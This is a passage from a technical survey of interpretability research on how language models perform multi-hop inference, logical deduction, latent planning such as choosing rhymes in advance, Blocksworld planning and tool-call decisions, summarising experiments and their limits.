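The result was weaker on natural language, but in a different way on each task. On ProofWriter, adding irrelevant statements cut the first score from 45 to 9, while LLaMA's accuracy fell only from 95% to 86%. LLaMA presumably still found the right statements most of the time, in a way that averaged attention doesn't show. On ARC, the probe identified the useful statements almost perfectly, but LLaMA got nearly half the questions wrong.

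Hou and colleagues tested causation only on the synthetic task. Removing the 10% of GPT-2's heads that focused most on numbers of a particular size lowered accuracy a lot, but removing 40% of the heads that focused on particular positions barely changed it. For LLaMA, they found a correlation on ProofWriter, where samples of questions with a higher score for the level in the tree also had higher accuracy (r = 0.71). The ProofWriter problems had trees of depth 1 at most, so they provide little evidence about longer chains.

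### Two facts and the entity between them

A language model can complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" by combining two facts that are not in the prompt: John Lennon performed "Imagine", and Yoko Ono was his wife. Lennon, who links the two facts, is called the bridge entity. Small transformers can learn to combine two such facts through grokking, but a pretrained model may instead have learned to associate "Imagine" directly with Yoko Ono, because many texts mention both. If the model does combine the facts, it should form an internal representation of Lennon, and changing that representation should change the answer.

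Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for the two steps separately in LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used 45,595 prompts covering 52 combinations of facts. On the "Imagine" prompt, their tests would work like this:

1. For the first step, they put "Imagine" in place of another song and decode the activation at the end of the title. If the model has identified the performer, Lennon's name should become more likely.
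2. For the second step, they push that activation further towards Lennon. The model's predictions should then move closer to the ones it makes for "The spouse of John Lennon is".

The first test succeeded in about 70% of cases and the second in 60%, against 50% by chance. Both succeeded together in about 40%, against 25% by chance. These results are modest, especially since any movement in the right direction, however small, counted as a success. Results varied widely across combinations, and for up to 23% of them, the evidence for two-step inference appeared in more than 80% of cases. Larger models did better on the first step but not on the second.

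In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) examined when each step happens in six LLaMA and Pythia models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They read the activations with Patchscopes, which copies an activation into a separate prompt designed to make the model describe it in words. If the activation at the end of "Imagine" makes the model write about John Lennon, that activation contains the bridge entity.

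On questions the models got right, Biran and colleagues could decode the bridge entity at the end of the title in 46% to 75% of cases, depending on the model, and the answer at the last token of the prompt in 71% to 86%. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the bridge first appeared around layer 8 on average and the answer around layer 17, which is the order one would expect from two successive lookups. When they blocked attention between the two positions or decoded what passed between them, they found signs of information moving from the first position to the second, mostly in the middle layers.

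It also suggests one way the model can fail. Each layer of a transformer has its own weights, so a fact that early layers can retrieve may be unavailable in later ones. If the model identifies Lennon only after the layers that can retrieve his wife's name, it cannot go back to those layers, even though it answers both single-step questions correctly.

In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge entity appeared later on failed questions, around layer 12 instead of layer 9. But the delay was tiny in LLaMA 2 7B, and in two of the six models the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier on failed questions. A delay can therefore explain only some of the failures.

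Biran and colleagues tested the idea more directly with back-patching. They ran a question the model had answered incorrectly, stored an activation from a later layer, then ran the question again with that activation inserted at the same position in an earlier layer. The early layers could then use a result that had originally been computed too late for them. For 32% to 66% of the incorrectly answered questions, depending on the model and the position, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer.

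This is an upper limit on what back-patching could repair, because Biran and colleagues counted a question as repaired if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, and some successes may be due to chance, since the model already knew both facts and may have ranked the right answer just below its first choice. Using the method on new questions would require a rule for picking the layers. Biran and colleagues acknowledge this and expect chain-of-thought prompting to work far better.

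According to Pan and colleagues, Yu and colleagues built on this diagnosis in 2025 by adding a mechanism that lets earlier layers read from later ones, which considerably improved accuracy on two-step questions. Yu and colleagues also found a different cause of failure, in which the model represents the bridge entity so strongly that it outweighs the answer. On the "Imagine" prompt, the model would then favour Lennon over Ono.

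### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey and colleagues, who also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, provide the clearest demonstration on a commercial model. They gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to raise the score of "Austin".

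Lindsey and colleagues then replaced the Texas features with California features from another prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is better evidence than a probe or a drop in accuracy after ablation could give, because the two-step account predicts which wrong answer should appear, and random damage would be unlikely to produce the capital of California.

The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so both routes contributed to the answer. This result comes from one prompt about a famous city and doesn't show how often the model would combine two facts it had never seen together.

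### Removing the direct route

In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) designed a test for that. Their example of a bad question asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States. But a model could answer correctly without working out the year, because Johansson is American and "United States" is a good guess for almost any question about a country.

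The researchers searched 4.8 billion documents and kept only two-step questions whose first and last entities never appeared in the same document. They tested 41 models on the remaining 7,232 questions. For each model, they excluded questions it still answered correctly with the person removed, and those where it wrote the bridge entity, which links the two facts, before answering. Each model's score was the share of questions it answered correctly among those for which it knew both single facts.

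GPT-4o scored 7.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 8.4%. On average, scores were about a third of those on a comparison set with almost the same mix of question types but no protection against shortcuts. Stricter scoring may explain part of this drop, since the comparison scores also included lucky guesses and answers that mentioned the bridge entity. GPT-4o scored 92.8% when it could write out its steps, so it could combine the facts once it had written down the bridge entity.

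The low totals mostly reflect questions whose bridge is a year, which make up about 96% of the set. GPT-4o scored 5.7% on those. When the bridge was a country, as in "The country where [a university] is located has the national anthem named", it scored 84.5%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 82.6%. Yang and colleagues suspect that models see facts about a country together more often in training. These were among the best models of 2024, and newer ones may well do better, but the gap shows that results on one kind of fact don't reliably predict results on another. The Dallas prompt is probably one of the easier ones, because its bridge, Texas, is much more like a country than a year.

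Yang and colleagues could rule out the direct route almost entirely in one model, OLMo 7B, because its developers released all its training text in order. This let the researchers check that the first and last entities had never appeared in the same training sequence. On 110 questions, the model learned both single facts at some point and was probably not guessing. It answered 13 of these correctly at some stage, and in 12 of those cases it had learned the single facts first. Two-step inference without a shortcut therefore does arise from ordinary pretraining, but rarely in a model of this size.

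Shortcuts are the main obstacle to extending a mechanism found in toy tasks to natural questions, because a model can use them to reach the same correct answers. Researchers tend to analyse questions that a model answers correctly. These are more often about famous people and places, and texts about those are the most likely to mention the first and last entity together. Biran and colleagues tried to filter out direct associations between the two by dropping questions that a model could answer from the first entity or the relation alone, but Yang and colleagues argue that such filtering misses some of these associations.

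The difference affects whether correcting one of a model's facts also corrects the answers that depend on it. Suppose an engineer edits a model so that it names a different performer for "Imagine". If the model finds the spouse through the performer, its answer to the two-step question will change too, but if it has stored "Imagine" and "Yoko Ono" together, it will still give the old answer. According to Pan and colleagues, a 2024 study by Ju and colleagues traced such failures to neurons that link the first entity directly to the last.

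### Logic in symbols and in written steps

Logic problems avoid this threat if the names in them are arbitrary, because a model cannot have memorised whether A is true. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used prompts such as "A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is", where ¬ means "not" and the answer is "True". It tested Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on one- and two-step problems covering 11 rules of logic. The models had to answer immediately.

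Chen and colleagues ablated one part of the prompt at a time and found that, roughly, the facts mattered most in early layers, the expression for C in middle layers, and the final query in late layers. The query's late role is unsurprising, because any model has to produce its answer at the last position. But even when the expression came first in the prompt, it still mattered in later layers than the facts did, so the sequence isn't simply a result of the reading order.

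Chen and colleagues also patched single tokens and found that most of the effect came from tokens that end a segment, such as the "False" in "B is False". On harder problems, the truth values in the facts still affected the answer in late layers, as if the models had to retrieve them again.

They then sorted attention heads into three roles by what the heads attend to. Splitting heads attend to commas, transmission heads gather information within a segment, and fact-retrieval heads attend back to the truth values. In Qwen3-14B, ablating 64 fact-retrieval heads reduced the gap between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers by 0.74 (the largest possible gap is 1). Ablating 64 heads without an assigned role left the gap almost unchanged.

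This division did not hold in the other two model families. Mistral's accuracy collapsed even when Chen and colleagues ablated heads with no assigned role. Llama started at only 60% to 69% accuracy on a true-or-false task, and ablating eight heads of any role lowered it nearly as much as ablating 64.

The choice of prompts adds to the doubt about Llama and Mistral. Chen and colleagues analysed only problems that a model got right both before and after they flipped a fact. The two models did this on 35% to 40% of problems, and random guessing would give 25%, so many of their successes may have involved no logic. Chen and colleagues did not test ordinary wording, which they call an open question.

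Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, came closer to it and let the models write out their steps. Their main format is still symbolic. The model keeps a list of known facts, such as A, K and F. It then writes which fact it will use, which rule it will apply and what follows (for example, A and Rule 4 give D), and repeats this until it reaches the conclusion.

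Nguyen and colleagues measured how confident models were at each token and found that most of the uncertainty lay in three decisions: which premise to pick, whether to add another premise, and which rule to apply. For each decision, they built pairs of prompts that differed only in a relevant fact or rule, and patched attention heads between them. They did this in five models from the Qwen3, Llama and phi families, with 4 to 30 billion parameters.

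For each decision, copying the activations of about 3% of a model's attention heads from the original run into the altered one restored nearly all of the original preference for a premise or a rule, and about 60% to 85% of the preference about whether to stop. The heads that extract the facts and rules from the prompt were in earlier layers. No small set of them accounted for most of the effect, probably because several heads carry the same information.

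Nguyen and colleagues retested the heads in two formats closer to ordinary written reasoning and found the same pattern. They also removed the most important heads for all three decisions, again about 3% of the total, while models worked on ProofWriter and ProntoQA, two sets of deduction problems in English. With the symbolic format, phi-4's accuracy fell to 41.0% on ProofWriter and 35.0% on ProntoQA, close to chance. With ordinary written steps, the models' accuracy fell to near chance on ProofWriter and nearly to zero on ProntoQA. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads had little effect.

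The attention heads that Nguyen and colleagues found using problems written with capital letters were also necessary for problems written in English sentences, so the finding transferred. For ProofWriter, this is a clear advance on 2023, when Hou and colleagues had found only a correlation.

The role of those heads in the English problems is less certain. ProntoQA questions are true-or-false, so guessing would score about 50%, and a score near zero suggests that the models lost more than their ability to reason logically. In one failed answer, the model no longer seemed to process the information in the prompt. Accuracy also fell on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, although by less. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that some of the damage may come from setting the heads' output to zero.

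The English in these benchmarks is also very regular. Every fact and rule appears in the text, and the conclusion follows strictly from them. A contract or a witness statement leaves out many premises because the reader already knows them.

### Commonsense

People supply such unstated premises from common sense, but there is much less evidence about how models do so. Lee, Lum and colleagues (*Causal Interventions on Causal Paths*, 2024) studied GPT-2 small on sentences such as "I opened an umbrella because it started raining". They first measured attention between the cause and the effect in sentences with "because" or "so", and found it mostly in the first two or three layers.

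Next, Lee and colleagues replaced one word to turn a sensible sentence into nonsense and patched activations between the two versions. A few attention heads in the later layers had the largest effect, and three of them stood out in most templates. The researchers suggest that the model first detects the grammar of an explanation and later checks whether its content makes sense.

The patching results could also have a simpler explanation, which is that the heads respond to unusual word combinations. Changing "eating a sandwich" to "singing a sandwich" replaces a common combination with a rare one, and a head that responds only to that rarity would respond the same way in a sentence with no cause or effect. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need sentence pairs in which the causal relation changes but the word combinations stay equally familiar.

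Activation patching works best with two prompts of equal length that differ in one relevant respect and have different, known answers. Such pairs are harder to write for commonsense inference than for logic, where a researcher can change "True" to "False", or for questions about capitals, where Dallas can become Oakland. If a prompt describes someone opening an umbrella because of the weather, it is unclear what to change. Opening one would still make sense in snow, and in sunshine it might be a parasol. Lee and colleagues give the example of changing "we went shopping because we were bored" to "because we were sleepy", but a sleepy person could also go shopping, for instance to buy coffee.

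The remedies for factual questions don't work for commonsense questions either. Yang and colleagues could confirm that a model had learned both single facts, but nobody can list everything a person uses to connect rain with umbrellas. Researchers also can't discard every pair of terms that appear together in text, because "rain" and "umbrella" often do, and that is probably how a model learns the connection.

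Pan and colleagues report that chains of thought often bring negligible gains on commonsense questions, in contrast to the enormous gain on two-step factual questions. One possible reason is that models answer many commonsense questions by association, in which case there would be no intermediate step comparable to a bridge entity for researchers to find.

In *METER*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by putting the relevant information in the prompt. Their benchmark has 4,145 passages, each with three questions: what caused an event, what would happen after some new action, and what would have happened if the past had been different. They excluded causes and effects that leading models could connect without the passage, so the benchmark leaves out most of what people mean by common sense.

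Gemini 3 Pro answered 93.5% of the questions about causes correctly but only 73.1% of those about what would have happened if the past had been different. People scored 95.8% and 91.0%. To look for an explanation, Li and colleagues examined a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on 500 examples in which they had marked the relevant evidence. They used saliency scores, which estimate how much one part of a prompt influences another.

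On questions about causes, the evidence influenced the chosen option more when the model was right (0.169) than when it was wrong (0.125). On counterfactual questions, its influence was low whether the model was right (0.110) or wrong (0.099). Li and colleagues infer that the model relies less on the passage for these harder questions. That is plausible, but the scores on these questions differ little between right and wrong answers, and they do not show what the model computes from the evidence it does use.

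Li and colleagues also repeated the relevant evidence in a separate part of the prompt, which raised accuracy by 2.5 to 4.6 percentage points. This supports the idea that models underuse the passage, but finding the relevant sentences is part of the task, and a person had already selected them.

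## Planning inside language models

In planning, a model starts with a goal and has to choose steps that lead to it, whereas in the inference tasks above it has to find the final answer. A model can write out its plan before it acts. It may also settle on a later word or goal internally without writing it down, which researchers call latent planning. Someone who monitors a model by reading its text would miss a latent plan.

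Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for latent planning. The model must have an internal representation of a later word or concept, and that representation must have two effects:

1. **Forward planning:** it causes the model to produce the word or concept, at some point after the next token.
2. **Backward planning:** it causes the model to write something beforehand that makes the word fit.

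A model might complete the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant". A representation of "accountant" meets both conditions if it makes the model write "an" instead of "a", and then "accountant".

Many earlier studies used a lower standard, counting it as planning if a probe trained on a model's current activations could predict later words. Hanna and Ameisen's counterexample is a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. At 4, a probe could probably predict that 10 will come three numbers later, but the model doesn't need to plan for 10 because it only has to add 2 each time.

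Forward planning isn't enough either. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the model would have written "is" whatever the capital was called, so it did not choose that word to prepare for Austin.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

The best-known case of latent planning comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku. When Lindsey and colleagues asked it for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the researchers had set out to show that the model did not plan ahead. They expected it to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

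The attribution graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break between the two lines. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at that point, before the model wrote any of the second line.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The whole phrase changed, since "like a starving" would not lead naturally to "habit". They also traced the word "like" and found that the "rabbit" features had promoted it through features for comparisons. These results meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. Adding a "green" feature from another poem could make the line end in "green", although the line then no longer rhymed. These interventions worked only at the line break.

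Lindsey and colleagues then added "rabbit" or "green" features in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the planned word 70% of the time. This figure measures forward planning because it counts only the last word. Some of the published lines also lead up to that word well, such as "Upon the meadow's verdant green" in a poem about moonlight. Others are more forced, such as one in which a chatbot "tried to be helpful and green".

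Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the model may not have planned, or their tool may have lacked a feature for the word. They say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published cases are a biased sample of successes. The graphs take the model's attention patterns as given, so they don't show why the model attended to one word and not another. Anthropic adds that a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of human work to understand, and even then the method captures only a fraction of the computation.

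The couplet is therefore good evidence that Haiku can plan a word ahead. How often it does so is much less certain.

### Looking for the same thing in Qwen-3

Outside researchers cannot repeat the experiment on Haiku because Anthropic has not released the model's weights. Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in five open models from the Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They began with prompts like the one about the accountant, where the model has to write "a" or "an" before a noun it has not yet produced.

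All five models usually wrote "a" when it was correct. On prompts that needed "an", the two smallest models always wrote "a", the 4B and 8B models did better, and the 14B model was right more than 80% of the time. The smaller models sometimes failed even when they could identify the later word. In a similar task that began "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", they could work out that one dog remained but still wrote "are".

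Hanna and Ameisen then used transcoders to find features for the planned word, such as "accountant", that were active before the model wrote the article. They intervened in two ways:

- When a model had answered correctly, they set these features to zero. The probability of a correct "an" fell, while "a" was hardly affected.
- When a model had answered incorrectly, they multiplied the features by five. The probability of a correct "an" rose sharply, including in the 4B and 8B models. Multiplying random features did not help.

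This asymmetry makes sense if "a" is the default, because a model then needs information about the noun only when it overrides that default. The 4B and 8B models apparently have part of the mechanism, but far fewer of their planning features were active when they failed on "an".

A less interesting explanation is that the vector for "accountant" happens to resemble the one for "an" and so raises the score of "an" directly. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features while holding all other features fixed. The effects were much weaker, so most of the influence must pass through other features, such as those for writing an article. The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single long word, but that is harder to believe of "is 1 dog left", where the larger models also planned.

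Couplets require the model to look further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen generated 985 opening lines on 43 topics and had each model write a second line. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% counting vowel-only rhymes such as "craze" and "page".

The larger models mostly produced rhymes without planning the line. The rhyme had little effect on how they began it. Later, features that mark the approaching end of a line made them attend to the end of the first line, where they picked up the sound they needed. Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find this strategy in Haiku.

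To test for planning directly, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and boosted those from a different couplet. The 8B and 14B models then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so there was some forward planning. The rest of the line often changed too, but that alone does not show that it changed in a way that prepared for the new rhyme.

The researchers removed the last word from both the original second line and the one written under steering, then had the steered model finish each. If the line written under steering had prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often after it than after the original line, but it did so about equally often after both. Without steering, the model returned to the original rhyme in nearly 60% of cases, even when finishing the line written under steering.

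The models showed a few signs of planning over shorter distances. In some couplets, the 14B model had a feature for a word such as "night" shortly before it wrote "in the night". When the researchers steered models with such features in 100 story excerpts, the models sometimes built a suitable phrase around the word, such as "had a recurring dream". Larger models did this more often, but few outputs contained the word, prepared for it and made sense.

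### Where the rhyme is stored and whether the model uses it

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion. They found signs of planning in all 23 models they tested, which came from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families and had 1 to 32 billion parameters. To steer a couplet from one rhyme to another, such as from "sick" to "pain", they subtracted the average activation at the end of lines that rhyme with "sick" from the average for lines that rhyme with "pain". They then added the difference to the activation at a single token at the end of the first line.

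Steering changed the rhyme in every model, and it also changed the words before the rhyme. Without steering, Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards rhymes with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Maar and colleagues then removed the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model supply a new last word. In every model, the new word had the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the second line led towards that rhyme. Steering also changed "an" to "a" before a noun in answers to questions.

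The two groups disagree less than their conclusions suggest. A line can pass Maar and colleagues' test even if only its last few words point to the rhyme, as "golden" points to "light", and Hanna and Ameisen also found planning within short phrases. Hanna and Ameisen's automatic search also missed some rhyme features, so their steering may have been too weak to reshape a whole line.

Where the researchers intervened matters more. Maar and colleagues mostly steered the last word of the first line, which the model has to rhyme with. Changing its representation from "sick" to "pain" is much like giving the model a different first line. The model may then use that earlier word when it produces the rhyme, as Qwen-3 did, without having planned an ending in advance. The line break is a better place to test for a plan, because it comes after the rhyme word and has no sound of its own. Steering there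 had a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the two positions in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They first trained probes to predict the rhyming word from the activations at the line break. In the largest model of each family, these probes did clearly better than probes on the first word of the second line. In ordinary prose, a probe predicting the token eight positions ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. At the line break, the models therefore had information about the rhyme that they do not normally have about later words.

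Ma and Rui then used activation patching to test whether the models relied on it. For example, they ran each model on a line ending in "fright" and replaced its activations at one token with those from a line ending in "fear". The table shows how often the second line rhymed with the new word when they replaced the activations in every layer.

| Model | Patched at the rhyme word | Patched at the line break |
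|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time, patching at the rhyme word changed the rhyme in the early layers, while from around layer 30 patching at the line break changed it instead. Five attention heads carried most of the information from the rhyme word to the line break. Patching these heads along that path produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, close to the 63% from replacing the full activation at the best single layer.

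The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, and the 95% confidence interval for the 63% figure runs from 48% to 78%. This uncertainty is too small to explain the difference between Gemma-3-27B and the other models. Model size does not explain the difference either, because Llama-3.1-70B is much larger than Gemma-3-27B.

These results justify Hanna and Ameisen's doubts about probes. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, a probe can predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break, yet changing those activations has almost no effect. The explanation from Haiku transfers only in part, because several models hold this information at the line break but most of those tested, unlike Haiku, do not rely on it there. Patching shows that Gemma-3-27B does use a rhyme sound at the line break, but this is less specific than a plan to write "rabbit".

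### Planning with actions

In a couplet, the model has to end the line on one suitable word, and almost any grammatical wording before it will work. In Blocksworld, a standard test of planning, the model has to rearrange stacks of blocks one block at a time. The model can pick up a block only if nothing is on top of it, so each move affects which moves are possible next.

Men, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking the Future*, studied Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7B on this task. They fine-tuned both models on optimal plans and simplified the format so that the models only had to fill in blanks. One of their examples starts with a black block, a green block, and a stack with white on gray on red on blue. The goal is to put gray on black and leave white on the table:

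1. Pick up ___ (white)
2. Stack white on top of ___ (table)
3. Pick up ___ (gray)
4. Stack gray on top of ___ (black)

The format already specifies how many steps the model needs and whether to pick up or put down a block. The hardest problems had six blocks and six steps. The two models completed 61% and 63% of these plans, and Men and colleagues analysed 400 correct ones.

A probe on Llama's activations at the first step could predict the answer to the sixth step with an accuracy of 0.51, well above random guessing among six colours. Accuracy increased as the sixth step came closer. Men and colleagues conclude that the model stores some of its decisions in advance.

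The goal is in the prompt, though, and may reveal later answers. In the example above, gray on black is the only new stack, so a probe could guess that the last answer is "black" from a representation of the goal alone, even if the model had not worked out that white must move first. The even-number example has the same weakness, and Men and colleagues did not report a comparison that would rule it out.

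In a causal test, they also hid the colours in all earlier steps from the model's attention, then revealed one step at a time. In Vicuna, revealing only the second step raised the probability of the correct sixth answer by 0.24. This shows that the model uses its history, but not that an expected later step influences an earlier one. They take the result as evidence that the model doesn't plan greedily, one step at a time, but a greedy model would also need information about which blocks had already moved.

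### Knowing the rules and following them

Planning also requires distinguishing legal actions from illegal ones. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) fine-tuned versions of Gemma2 9B to write complete plans in two environments. They stopped each plan at a random step, listed every possible next action, and trained probes to separate the legal actions from the illegal ones.

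The probes could distinguish legal from illegal actions and identify some facts about the current state, such as which block is on which, but not others. In some models, the activations distinguished legal from illegal actions even though the probabilities the model assigned to those actions did not do so reliably, so a model can contain a rule without fully using it.

Models trained on random sequences of legal moves generally learned the environment better than models trained on optimal plans, probably because optimal plans visit fewer states. The analysis covered only plans in which every step was legal, and it did not show that the models used the information the probes found.

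Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing the Barriers of Language Agents in Planning*, approached the question from the prompt. They used Blocksworld and TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which the model has to put together a trip that fits a budget and other requirements. They removed one part of the prompt at a time and measured how much less likely each step of the model's plan became:

score = P(step | full prompt, earlier steps) − P(step | prompt with one part removed, earlier steps)

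The constraints scored below 25 for every model, on a scale where 100 means that one part dominates. If a model chose an item in TravelPlanner for its price, hiding the price should make that choice much less likely. Hiding most attributes made little difference. The influence of the user's request also declined as the plan progressed, and so did the models' success rates. Xie and colleagues conclude that agents give too little weight to constraints and that the goal guides them less and less as they plan.

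As with other forms of input attribution, the scores can be interpreted in more than one way. When Xie and colleagues removed the constraints from the Blocksworld prompt, Llama-3.1-70B's success rate fell from 38.8% to 9.8%, so a component with a low score can evidently still be essential. A fine-tuned Qwen2-7B scored 45.4% with or without the constraints, presumably because it had learned them in training.

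The request's influence may also decline because the formula leaves the earlier steps in place. Once an agent has written two days of a trip to Chicago, the third day is fairly predictable without the original request. The agents in this study had all the information in the prompt and did not use tools, and the models date from 2024, so their success rates are a poor guide to current agents.

### Reasoning models and renamed actions

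Newer reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, so they can try out a plan in text. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) examined one of them, QwQ-32B, on a version of Blocksworld that keeps the rules but changes the words, so that "pick up" might become "attack". This keeps the model from relying on what it learned in training about picking up blocks.

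QwQ-32B solved 96% of ordinary four-block puzzles but only 35% of those in the original disguise. It wrote about 16,000 tokens on average for the disguised puzzles. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which lacks this kind of reasoning training, solved 38% of the ordinary puzzles and none of the disguised ones.

Kharlapenko and colleagues created 14 more versions of the puzzle, each with different words for the actions, and compared the model's activations on those words. Its representations of "attack" and other stand-ins for "pick up" became more similar until about 7,000 tokens into its reasoning. The model seemed to be learning what each word meant in the puzzle.

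To test whether the later representations helped, researchers took them from solved puzzles and added them early in the reasoning on other puzzles. Accuracy rose by up to 10 percentage points for some disguises, though the average gain was smaller. Representations averaged over all the disguises worked best. In early layers, even random vectors improved accuracy, perhaps because they weakened the words' usual meanings. Subtracting the learned representations lowered accuracy by 2.9 percentage points more than subtracting mismatched ones, at the best choice of layers.

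The representations probably contribute to QwQ-32B's success, but they explain little of it. The model kept a reasonable accuracy even when the researchers replaced the activations for all the actions with a single vector. The base model that QwQ-32B was built on also developed similar representations when given QwQ's reasoning, so the reasoning model may differ only in producing the long text in which these representations can develop. Knowing that "attack" means "pick up" is necessary for planning, but it doesn't explain how the model decides what to pick up first.

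Researchers often cannot see even the full reasoning of commercial models. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) includes a summary of a Gemini model's reasoning on a problem with 50 blocks, which is all the public interface provides. The model wrote as if the blocks formed towers, although the prompt listed their positions in no particular order. The researchers suspected that the model had recognised Blocksworld from training, so they reformulated the problem.

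### From a later word to a later action

Working towards a line that ends in "rabbit" and clearing a block to reach the one beneath it both require a later goal to influence what the model does now. There is causal evidence that a planned word influences earlier ones, at least in Haiku, in Gemma-3-27B, and in Qwen-3's choice between "a" and "an". But a single word is a small plan. The model can end the line with "rabbit" whether or not it writes "like" first, whereas in Blocksworld it cannot pick up the gray block until it has moved the white one. A planner has to track how each action changes the situation, order the steps, and abandon a plan that breaks a rule.

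Neural networks can learn to look ahead when choosing actions. The small transformer that finds paths through trees works backwards from its goal. Jenner and colleagues (2024, cited by Ma and Rui) found mechanistic evidence of learned look-ahead in a chess-playing network. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes planning in a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. In all three cases, the rules never change and the input shows the whole situation, whereas an agent repairing a program may not know which files matter until it opens them.

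None of these studies of language models has tested planned actions the way Lindsey and colleagues tested the planned word "rabbit". Researchers would have to find the representation of a step that the model has not yet taken, replace it with another, and check that the model takes the new step and also changes its preparations. If the replacement only means that gray has to go on green instead of black, white still has to move first, so the opening moves would be the same with or without a plan. A better test would change the later step to one that requires clearing a different block.

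A model acting as an agent may also need latent plans less than a model writing a poem, because the agent can write its plan down and reread it later. Whether a written plan directs the rest of a long trace is a separate question.

However, results from small models trained mainly to predict text may understate how much current agents plan. Hanna and Ameisen point out that such training does little to encourage a model to prepare for later words. If the model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the training text supplies "an" anyway, and the model continues from there. In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own mistakes, which could make planning more useful. Hanna and Ameisen offer this as a hypothesis, which their experiments did not test.

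## Tool calls in agents

Agents do much of their work through tool calls. In a tool call, the model writes a structured request, such as the name of a search tool and a query, and the surrounding software runs the request and adds the result to the context. An agent wastes time and money if it searches when it could have answered directly, and it may do something irreversible if it sends an email when it should have asked a question.

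These decisions are hard to explain because the prompt has so many parts. Besides the user's request, it contains instructions about the agent's role, a description (or schema) of each tool and its arguments, a template for calls, and often a long history of messages and results. A researcher can make a pair of prompts for activation patching by changing a name in the apple prompt. In a prompt with thousands of tokens and 30 tools, almost any part could affect the decision, so it isn't obvious which one to change.

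*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) found a suitable change in simple coding requests, then tried the resulting explanation in long agent conversations. Few other studies test so directly whether a finding from simplified prompts holds in a working setting.

### One changed verb

Gong and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a programming problem and a tool for writing files. The model tended to call the tool when the request began with a verb such as "write" or "save", and to reply in text when it began with "discuss" or "explore", even though the rest of the prompt was identical. Qwen3 opens every tool call with a special marker, so its first token shows which it chose, and a long agent prompt becomes a task with a one-token answer.

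The researchers built 500 pairs of prompts that differed only in this verb, using problems in Python, Java and C++. They used 300 pairs for analysis and 200 for testing. They kept only pairs in which the verb flipped the decision, so the contrast is cleaner than in a random sample of requests.

Patching showed that the information is at the verb in early layers and later moves to the last position of the prompt, where the model predicts its first token. At layer 24 of 36, copying the activation at that position from the "write" prompt into the "discuss" prompt produced a tool call in every test pair.

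Gong and colleagues then computed a single vector for all prompts:

tool-call vector = average over the 300 pairs of (h_write − h_discuss)

Here h is the layer 24 residual stream at the last position. Adding the vector to the "discuss" prompts in the test set raised the tool-call rate from 0% to 100%, and subtracting it from the "write" prompts lowered the rate from 100% to 0%. Adding the vector also raised the marker's average logit from 25.1 to 32.5, close to its normal value of 32.3 on "write" prompts.

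Random vectors of the same length had a much smaller effect. In a separate check at layer 24, adding a random vector produced tool calls on 18.7% of the "discuss" prompts, so some of these decisions must be easy to change.

### From coding requests to customer service

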